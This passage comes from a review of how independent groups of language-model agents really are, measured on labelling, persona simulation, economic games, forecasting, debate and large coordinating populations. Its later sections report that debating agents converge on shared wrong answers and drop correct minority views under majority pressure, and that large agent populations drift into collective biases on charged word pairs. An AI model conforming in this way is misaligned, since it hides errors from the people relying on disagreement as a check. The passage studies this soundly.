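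Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the panel's shares and the people's. One human label drawn at random has an expected error of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, and m labels have an expected error of 0.54/m. If all 32 models choose the first label, their error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so the panel is worth 0.54/0.26, or 2.1 people, although it contains only one judgement. If people split 90 to 10 and every model chose the more common label, the panel would be worth nine people.

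Li and colleagues also measured variety by computing the Vendi score of order 2 from the similarity of the models' deviations from the human shares. They then found how many random human labels would give the same score. The last row comes from a different panel of 32 models, which judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic.

| Dataset | Kish formula | People with the same error | People with the same variety |
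|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Toxic comments | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

The Kish values are no higher than those for Kohli's nine judges, so the larger panel added nothing by this measure. For the first three datasets, Li and colleagues estimate that the value in the third column for 32 models is 94% to 96% of what it would be with an unlimited number of similar models.

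The human labels in this comparison are again random draws that are independent given the item. Because the target is the distribution of human labels, a large enough crowd matches it perfectly by definition, and no panel of models could do better. The result is useful to an organisation that wants to predict how people would label something, but it doesn't show how many people the panel could replace in finding errors.

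The result also depends on how many human labels are used to estimate the target. When Li and colleagues estimated the MNLI target from only five labels per item, the variety measure fell from 4.24 people to 3.35. An error in the target shifts every model's deviation in the same direction, so the models look more alike. Kim and colleagues' hand-rated CVs had the same problem.

### Simulated populations

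Researchers also use persona prompts to simulate populations, such as survey respondents or test users. In these simulations, variety matters more than shared errors, because the simulated people should differ as much as real people do.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same 1,144 personas. Each persona combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, hobbies and levels of five personality traits. The models answered as each persona, rating 44 statements from a standard personality questionnaire on a five-point scale. The comparison group was 2,058 people in the United States who had answered the same questionnaire. Each person's or persona's 44 ratings form a point in a space of 44 dimensions, so a population is a cloud of points. The paper describes these clouds with four measures.

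Coverage measures how much of the human cloud the personas reach. Each person is the centre of a sphere just large enough to include a fixed number of their nearest human neighbours, and coverage is the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one persona. People score 1 by definition, because every sphere contains other people, but a fresh sample of people would probably score somewhat lower.

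The Hopkins statistic measures whether the personas form clusters. It compares the distances from random locations to the nearest persona with the distances from randomly chosen personas to their nearest neighbours. If the first distances add up to 3 and the second to 1, the statistic is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A value near 0.5 indicates a random spread, near 1 tight clusters, and near 0 an even grid.

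Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the points vary in around any given point, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface, doubling the distance quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2^d.

The effective number of answer options is the Hill number of order 2 for the shares of a population choosing each rating, averaged over the 44 statements. It is 1 if everyone gives the same rating and 5 if all five ratings are equally common.

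| Population | Local intrinsic dimension | Coverage | Effective answer options | Hopkins statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.4 | 1.00 | 3.69 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3 | 0.47 | 3.36 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 0.80 | 2.98 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 0.64 | 3.23 | 0.70 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| HER-32B | 6.8 | 0.38 | 3.58 | 0.65 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 22.3 | 0.06 | 4.49 | 0.50 |

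Seven of the eight models had a dimension between 4.6 and 7.3, at most half the human value. Their personas also clustered more than people do. Much of this difference does not show up in the number of options. Llama-3.1-8B's personas used the rating scale almost as fully as people did, but their ratings of different statements were far more correlated, so the population varied in fewer ways.

MiniMax-M2-Her, which its developer built for role-play, is the exception. Its personas varied in more directions than people, but they reached only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. They also followed their instructions poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.41 between assigned and expressed trait levels, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for the other models. When each persona introduced itself three times, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in this model's language. Its high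 dimension is therefore probably noise, since random ratings would also vary in many directions.

The result also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, which chose the middle rating for 83.7% of the personality statements, used the most answer options of any model on 131 moral dilemmas (4.27). Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, used the fewest on the dilemmas (1.20). Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so the higher figure doesn't show that CoSER-Llama-8B resembles people on moral questions.

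Adding personas did not close the gap between models and people. Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurements on samples of 50 to 1,100 personas. Human samples quickly approached their full values. The models' coverage and dimension rose slowly and stayed far below the human values, while their clustering moved further from a natural spread. A company that simulates customers with one model would therefore gain little variety by going from one thousand personas to one million.

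### Following a persona too closely

The models that followed their personas most faithfully exaggerated the differences between those personas. Five models had a rank correlation above 0.9 between assigned and expressed trait levels. In all five, the average scores of personas with high and low levels of a trait were more than six within-group standard deviations apart. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with typical gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups.

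That comparison overstates the exaggeration, because ordinary human groups, such as men and women, aren't selected for their trait levels. If a trait follows a bell curve, people in its top and bottom thirds are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. A gap of six or more standard deviations is still larger, and 13.7 is much larger.

The design of the personas may also cause some of the clustering. The personas combine three levels of each of five traits, which gives 243 combinations, and a model that follows these exactly will produce clusters around them. But Xiao and colleagues also plotted Qwen3-32B's answers for profiles of the 2,058 real people, and those answers formed separate clusters too. The artificial combinations therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, although two-dimensional plots can exaggerate clusters.

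Further training for role-play didn't help. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of the same model trained on literary characters. None of the eight models tested was a general-purpose frontier model, and seven had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so larger models might do better. Within the Qwen family, however, the 32-billion-parameter model had lower coverage and a lower dimension than the 4-billion-parameter one.

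### Decision games

Economists have compared models with people in games about sharing, trust and cooperation. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds that models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the game-theoretic solution. In one study of the prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Most of these studies compare average behaviour, which doesn't show how many different policies a group contains. At least two had no human group, and many of the others took their human results from earlier experiments.

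Teo suggests that in well-known games, models reproduce the textbook solution, while people depart from it because they can't work it out fully. If so, copies of a model would all give the same answer in such games. The prisoner's dilemma result doesn't fit this explanation, because the textbook solution to a single round is to defect, and the model cooperated more often than people did.

The few results on variety show more of it among people than among AI models. One study in Teo's list simulated a market over time and found less heterogeneous behaviour among models than among people. In a trust game, where one player decides how much money to send to another, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that people's decisions had twice the standard deviation of those of ChatGPT-4, Bard or Claude. These models are now old. A literature summary in *LLM Agents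 as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) concludes that models look human in aggregate but become more deterministic as their capability increases.

A model can look more typical of people than people do because its answers vary less. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses a test that measures how common a model's answers are among human answers. Suppose 60% of people choose one action, 30% a second and 10% a third. A randomly chosen person's action has an average probability of 0.46 in the human data (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while an agent that always takes the most common action scores 0.60. A thousand such agents would score higher on average than a thousand randomly chosen people, even though the agents all follow the same policy.

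Models also deviate from human behavior in different directions. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek contributed more to a shared pot than people did, and Qwen contributed less. GPT and Llama avoided risk more than people did, while DeepSeek and Qwen avoided it less. A mixed-model group could therefore make choices with a more human-like spread than copies of one model would. However, the range of four models' typical choices isn't the same as the range of human choices.

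Counting people's policies would be hard because people remember their previous answers, whereas agents can face the same decision repeatedly with no memory of earlier runs. In the trust game, 82 people made 492 decisions, six each. Some of the variation between those decisions may come from learning or boredom, so the larger human spread may reflect changes within each person as well as differences between people.

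### Forecasting

Forecasts allow a more direct comparison because events show who was right. In an early study, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. With so few questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that groups of models can approach the accuracy of human crowds, and that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that duplicates the other members.

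People do better in larger comparisons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models from 2024 with the combined forecast of users of the forecasting platform Metaculus. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 414 questions whose outcomes the models probably hadn't memorised, the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248, and the combined Metaculus forecast scored 0.100.

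The three models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the group's effective size at about 1.3, but this is the ceiling for an unlimited number of such models. The Kish formula gives 1.18 for three. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

These correlations may not be comparable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities that are independent of each other and of the events, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. Their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. People forecasting the same unpredictable events would also show a high correlation. A fair comparison would calculate the correlation for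 individual people on the same 568 questions, but Spiro had only their combined forecast.

All three models did, however, overestimate the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro found that before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people's biases across five topics resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models' biases came from human writing. If so, a model added to a group of people would be less independent of them than its different nature suggests. But the evidence consists of five averages, and the correlation for later questions was −0.28.

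Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral 7B, whose training data ended in March 2023, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They couldn't search the internet, so Douven compared each one with the market price on the date its training data ended. On 208 questions, the models' Brier scores were on average almost twice the market's, and the average of all 15 forecasts also had twice the market's error.

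On 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended, the plain average of the models' answers scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. A rule that learned a weight for each model from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. Douven found that the rule gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate ones, and concludes that the rule exploits the models' diversity.

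Caution could explain much of the gain. Douven's simplest useful formula converts the difference between two models' probabilities into a forecast that always lies between 27% and 73%. Forecasts near 50% avoid the heavy penalties for confident mistakes, whether or not they combine independent information. The formula scored 0.243, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so these rules show at most a small benefit from having 15 models.

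### Dependence among people

Groups of people also have fewer effectively independent members than their headcount. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, some of the programs that students had written separately failed on the same inputs. Clemen and Winkler showed how quickly the information gained from adding experts levels off when the experts' errors are correlated.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled experts as forming judgements from cues, such as a patient's test results. In the model, the correlation between two experts' judgements depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how the experts weight them and how consistently they apply those weights. Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between cues was a central factor.

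For example, suppose two doctors each average three test results, with no test in common, and any two tests correlate at 0.5. The doctors' judgements then correlate at 0.75. If each doctor averages ten tests instead, the correlation rises to 0.91, because averaging reduces the variation particular to each test but not the variation they share. Two experts can therefore agree almost perfectly without seeing any of the same evidence or talking to each other. Part of this agreement is justified, since both may be detecting a real illness. But if the tests all mislead for the same reason, both doctors will be wrong.

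Contact between people also makes their answers less independent. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Some saw the other participants' estimates or their average, and a control group saw neither. Seeing other people's estimates made the participants' own estimates less varied without reducing the error of the group's average, and it made participants more confident.

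This can mislead anyone who judges a crowd by how closely its members agree. Suppose ten people make independent estimates, then each moves halfway towards the group's average. The spread halves, but the average stays the same, so it is no more accurate. An observer who calculates the standard error from the new spread would conclude that the average is as precise as that of 40 independent people.

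Dependence doesn't always make a crowd less accurate. Traders on Manifold can see the current market price before they bet, so their judgements aren't independent. But they also bring new information, which changes the price as they trade. The 15 models had no contact with one another, yet the market's error was half that of their average.

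## Does the measured number hold in larger groups, in conversation and in rare cases?

An organisation will usually measure its agents in a small test where each agent answers ordinary items alone, but it may then run many more agents, let them talk to one another and give them unusual cases. Small tests have predicted the effective number in groups of up to 30 fairly well for copies of one model, but much less well for mixed-model groups. Conversation usually makes agents more alike. Even an exact figure from ordinary items is of little use for predicting how often all the agents will fail on the same rare item.

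### A correlation that depends on group size

The Kish formula has a ceiling only if the mean correlation stays the same as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna drop this assumption in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, whose title refers to rope-pulling experiments published in 1913, in which larger teams achieved less per person. They assume that the correlation in a group of N agents is c × N^(−β), where c sets the general level and β sets how fast the correlation falls as agents join. The Kish formula then becomes

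effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) × c × N^(−β)]

The value of β determines which of three regimes a group is in. The table uses c = 0.4.

| β | Regime | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard ceiling at 1/c | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 (between 0 and 1) | Slow growth, roughly N^β / c | 3.3 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 or more | Growth in proportion to N | 7.4 | 72 | 714 |

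For copies that answer separately, β should be zero. Whether two copies err together doesn't depend on how many others are answering, so adding copies leaves the mean correlation unchanged. The mean can fall if the added members differ from the existing ones, or if the measure depends on group size.

### Predicting thirty agents from five

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the law on copies of three small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Groups of up to 30 agents answered 724 four-option exam questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. For each question, they calculated the effective number of distinct answers from the entropy of the answers.

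They estimated c and β from groups of two, three and five agents, then predicted the results for groups of 7 to 30. The table gives the average error of those predictions, with the ordinary Kish formula for comparison.

| Group | Law with c and β | Kish formula with constant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Qwen | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Copies of Llama | 11.9% | 14.1% |
| Copies of Ministral | 5.8% | 6.6% |
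| Mix of the three models | 27.4% | 27.4% |

Two general-purpose growth curves did far worse, with errors of 32% to 81%. The extra parameter β improved the predictions only slightly, so an organisation with copies of one model could use the Kish formula with little loss of accuracy. The multiple-choice tests would have had a ceiling in any case because there were four options.

The close fit that the paper reports is weak evidence for the law. R² (the share of variation that a curve explains) was above 0.99 in most cases, but the researchers fitted the effective number divided by N. That ratio falls roughly as 1/N in any group whose effective number is small, so many curves would fit it closely. For copies of Llama debating GPQA questions, R² was 0.992, yet the fitted law gives 1.77 effective answers for 30 agents and the measured figure was 1.21. The paper's worked example is also inconsistent,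 because it lists an effective number of 3.25 for five agents and then derives a ceiling of 1.74 from the same data.

The largest group in the study had thirty agents, and Bertalanič and Fortuna advise running a new pilot for larger groups, so applying their results to a thousand agents would be a guess.

### Debate, second thoughts and irrelevant messages

The revision rounds had three versions. In debate, each agent read the other agents' answers and short explanations. In self-correction, it read only its own previous answer, formatted as a message from a colleague. In the third version, it read answers to unrelated questions. The comparison separates the effect of the other agents' arguments from the effect of a second attempt.

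The table gives the results for 30 copies of Qwen after the last round. The Kish values follow from the correlations.

| Task | Messages | Effective number of answers | Correlation of right-or-wrong scores | Kish formula | All 30 give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 1.79 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 26% |
| GSM-Hard | Own answer | 6.10 | 0.69 | 1.43 | 3% |
| GSM-Hard | Irrelevant | 6.44 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 2% |
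| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 30% |
| MMLU-Hard | Own answer | 1.21 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 24% |
| MMLU-Hard | Irrelevant | 1.37 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 14% |

On GSM-Hard, the number of distinct answers kept growing with group size (β was about 0.25) when agents saw only their own answers or irrelevant ones, but levelled off under debate. All three versions had a hard ceiling when measured on right-or-wrong scores.

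The two measures diverge because a numerical problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose 30 agents all get a problem wrong, and ten different wrong answers are equally common among them. Their effective number of answers is ten. If they all settle on one of those wrong answers after a debate, the number falls to one, but every agent's score is still zero. A single copy of Qwen solved only 10% of the GSM-Hard problems, so the figure of six mostly reflects different wrong answers, and a larger group produces more of them. A four-option test has only three wrong answers per question, so the two measures stay close.

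When agents give different wrong answers, an organisation can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. Debate removes much of that warning. On GSM-Hard, the 30 agents were unanimous on 47% of problems after debating, and more than half of those unanimous answers were wrong. With self-correction, they were unanimous on only 12% of problems, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong.

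The group's vote was no more accurate after debate than after self-correction. On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose from 10% for a single agent to 28.2% with self-correction and 26.4% with debate, so nearly all the gain came from answering again. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, which may explain why first attempts were so poor and second ones so much better. Debate also used about 46 times as much input text per effective agent, because each agent had to read 29 messages in every round.

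### How agreement spreads

Individual agents did learn from debate. In groups of ten on GSM-Hard, 8.8% of agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one during the debate, and 0.5% went the other way. But on MMLU-Hard, a right agent facing a wrong majority adopted the majority's answer 60% of the time, compared with 89% for a wrong agent facing a right majority. So if one agent in ten notices a dangerous clause during a review, discussion may persuade it that the clause is harmless.

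Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that each message with the most common answer converts a dissenter with a fixed probability, a. If an agent reads k messages in each of t rounds, the share of disagreement that remains is about (1 − a)^(k × t). Only the product k × t matters, so limiting each agent to a few contacts does not preserve disagreement if the conversation is proportionally longer. The experiments roughly support this. Among ten agents on GSM-Hard, two agents agreed 66% to 69% of the time after twelve messages each, whether the messages came from four colleagues over three rounds or two over six. After only two messages, agreement was 48% to 54%. The rule was less accurate for short conversations and for items on which the agents disagreed widely at the start.

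Conversation can also create dependence that difficulty doesn't explain. Bay and Yearick found almost no such dependence between separate answers to the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured each item's difficulty by first-round accuracy, and on MMLU-Hard they estimated a remaining correlation of 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after irrelevant messages. The self-correcting agents never saw one another's answers, so the 0.33 can't come from influence between them. It probably arises because revision changes how likely the model is to be right on each item, so first-round accuracy no longer measures difficulty correctly. The 0.74 therefore overstates the effect of debate, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.33 suggests that the effect is substantial.

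### Mixed groups and stronger models

Mixing the three models lowered c on MMLU-Hard from 0.85 to 0.54, which raised the ceiling from 1.18 to 1.86. But the measured number for 30 agents rose only from 1.12 to 1.34. The law gives 1.80 for c = 0.54, so the fit overstated the benefit of mixing. The gaps on the other two tasks were similar in size.

As a mixed group grows, each agent has more copies and reads more messages. A group of three has one agent per model and therefore no copies, while each agent in a group of 30 has nine. After debate, however, agents on the same model agreed 88% of the time and agents on different models 83%, so the copies can't account for much of the gap. The larger group more likely moves closer to consensus because each agent reads 29 messages per round, compared with two in a group of three. A pilot with five debating agents can't show this effect unless it also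 varies how much they read.

The mixed group wasn't always more accurate either. It was right on 44.5% of MMLU-Hard questions, compared with 57.9% for the Qwen copies, although the copies answered a larger set of questions.

Copies of stronger models agreed even more. Thirty copies of Qwen2.5-32B, which is more than four times the size of the 7B version, had an effective number of answers of 1.04 on MMLU-Hard and 1.03 on GPQA after debate. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, had 1.02 on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna predict that the most capable models will be close to one effective agent, but they tested only a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

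The agents agree partly because they are usually right. Qwen3-8B alone answers 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly, and five fully independent agents with that accuracy would average only about 1.4 effective answers. The measured 1.02 should therefore be compared with 1.4, not five. It is still lower, so the debate did add agreement.

### Teams that look for the best solution

When software can score a team's solutions, the team needs only one good solution. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied 11 such tasks in *The Interaction Tax*, including designing a molecule and planning a delivery route. Each team was made up of either copies of one model or a mix of models, drawn from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are now old.

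The table shows how much each way of working changed the score, compared with the same agents working alone and submitting the best of their solutions. Scores run from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known one.

| Way of working | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| A reviewer criticises and another agent revises | +0.044 | −0.035 |
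| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| One agent plans and others carry out parts | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Agents work alone, then one merges their solutions | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Ann and colleagues conclude that teams of different models lose their variety when the models read one another's complete solutions. They advise having the models work independently and selecting from their solutions at the end.

The averages depend heavily on one task, an overlap problem in mathematical analysis named after Paul Erdős. It accounted for almost all the same-model gain in the first two rows and nearly all the loss when reviewers worked with different models. The benefit of mixing models also depends heavily on this task. In a separate experiment on three tasks, mixing raised the score by 0.188 on average, but by only 0.014 without the Erdős task (confidence interval −0.109 to +0.139).

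The evidence that solutions converge is also mixed. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 when one agent merged independent proposals. In debates it was 0.312, the same as for repeated runs of a single model, so this measure shows neither a loss of variety in debate nor much extra variety from mixing models. The change from one round's solution to the next did shrink during mixed debates. That fits the idea that agents stay close to a solution they have read, but it doesn't measure how much the agents differ from one another.

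Critique helped when a fault was easy to find. In one task, teams had to pack valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, which an agent can check with one sum. Mixed debating teams produced a valid answer in all ten runs, and same-model teams in two. In another, teams had to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced, which an agent can check only by searching many combinations. Mixed teams never produced a valid answer to this task, while same-model teams did in six of ten runs.

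Ann and colleagues also report correlations between the models' results. On molecule design, these were −0.45, −0.33 and −0.20 for the three pairs of models, and on a problem about sets of numbers they were close to zero. They take this as a sign of independent errors, but they calculated the correlations across repeated runs of the same task, not across different items. Claude's third run and GPT-4o's third run have nothing in common except their number, so any correlation between them is probably chance. The standard deviation of such a correlation is about 0.5 with five runs per model and about 0.33 with ten. The positive correlations of 0.38 to 0.50 on a route-planning task are probably chance too. To find out whether the models fail on the same problems, the researchers would need to give them many problems of each kind.

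A better guide is how much average scores vary between models relative to how much scores vary between runs of one model, which is the resampling baseline. The variance between models was 15 times the variance within them on packing circles into a square, but only a fifth of it on the problem about sets of numbers. On the Erdős task, GPT-4o produced the same constant function in every run, so more runs would have added nothing.

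### Large groups that have to agree

A group of agents that must coordinate can also develop a preference that its members lack. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations of copies playing a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and is told nothing about the rest of the population.

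With two words and five encounters, there are only 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then simulated the agents from this table without running the models again. This let them study populations of many thousands of agents. They used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and 11 pairs of socially charged words.

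A single GPT-4o agent had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" more often as the number of agents grew. The last column gives the chance that two separate groups of the same size settle on the same word.

| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" | Chance that two groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 60% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96% |
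| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Two committees of three agents are almost independent of each other here, but two committees of a thousand always reach the same result. A second large committee would therefore provide no check on the first, even if the two never communicated.

Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test with 50 agents might find only a mild leaning when a larger population would always settle on the same word. But large Llama populations never reached consensus on two of the word pairs.

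The game rewards agreement, so its results are weak evidence about agents rewarded for being right. The populations were also all copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. Group size had similar effects in a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices.

Conformity doesn't seem to weaken in larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's opinion pulls on an agent in groups of 20 to 500, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the pull stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own leanings counted for less. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's theory, a pull that doesn't weaken with group size is enough to put a hard ceiling on the effective number of independent agents.

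### When every agent fails at once

A mean correlation mostly reflects errors on ordinary hard items. A blind spot that all the agents share but that affects only one item in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the mean, yet it may cause nearly all the cases in which every agent fails.

Suppose there are two groups of ten agents. Each agent is wrong on 5% of items, and the errors of any two agents in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. In both groups, about a tenth of the items are hard, and the agents err independently given the item. The second group also has a blind spot.

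| | No blind spot | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on hard items | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Error rate on other items | 2.70% | 2.72% |
| Items that all ten are certain to get wrong | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Mean correlation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kish formula | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Chance that all ten fail on an item | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Independent agents that would all fail as often | 5.3 | 3.1 |

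The two groups look identical by every ordinary measure, but total failure is about 800 times more common in the second, at 1 in 10,000 items compared with 1 in 8 million. Under the common-cause model with the same accuracy and correlation, the rate would be 1 in 200. A correlation of 0.1 can therefore occur with total failure rates from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 200. The difference between the two groups grows as agents are added. With a hundred agents, total failure almost never happens in the first group but still happens on 1 in 10,000 items in the second.

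These two groups have the same mean correlation, so no sample size can tell them apart by that measure. The organisation has to count the items that all ten agents miss. In a test of 1,000 items, the group with the blind spot has only a 10% chance of producing even one such item. For a 95% chance, the test needs about 30,000 items, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. The group without a blind spot would produce one in a test of that size less than 1% of the time, so a single genuine case would be strong evidence of a blind spot. If the organisation finds none in 30,000 items, it can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below 1 in 10,000.

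The test also needs a very accurate answer key. If the key is wrong on one item in 1,000, 30 of the 30,000 items are faulty. On about 20 of those, all ten agents will answer correctly and be marked wrong. These false failures would far outnumber the three real ones that a blind spot should produce, so a person has to check every item on which all ten agents are marked wrong. The flawed questions in Bradley's data also suggest that this check is needed.

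A targeted test needs far fewer contracts. Suppose the blind spot affects contracts in one unusual format, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the total, and all ten agents miss the dangerous clause in a tenth of them. This again gives one total failure in 10,000 contracts. If the organisation tests only contracts in that format, it needs just 29 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one total failure. It can then estimate the overall risk by multiplying the failure rate in that format by the format's share of all contracts. Reid and colleagues similarly propose testing fraud detectors separately on new schemes. But somebody has to suspect the format before it can be targeted, and neither kind of test can include a fraud scheme that nobody has invented yet.
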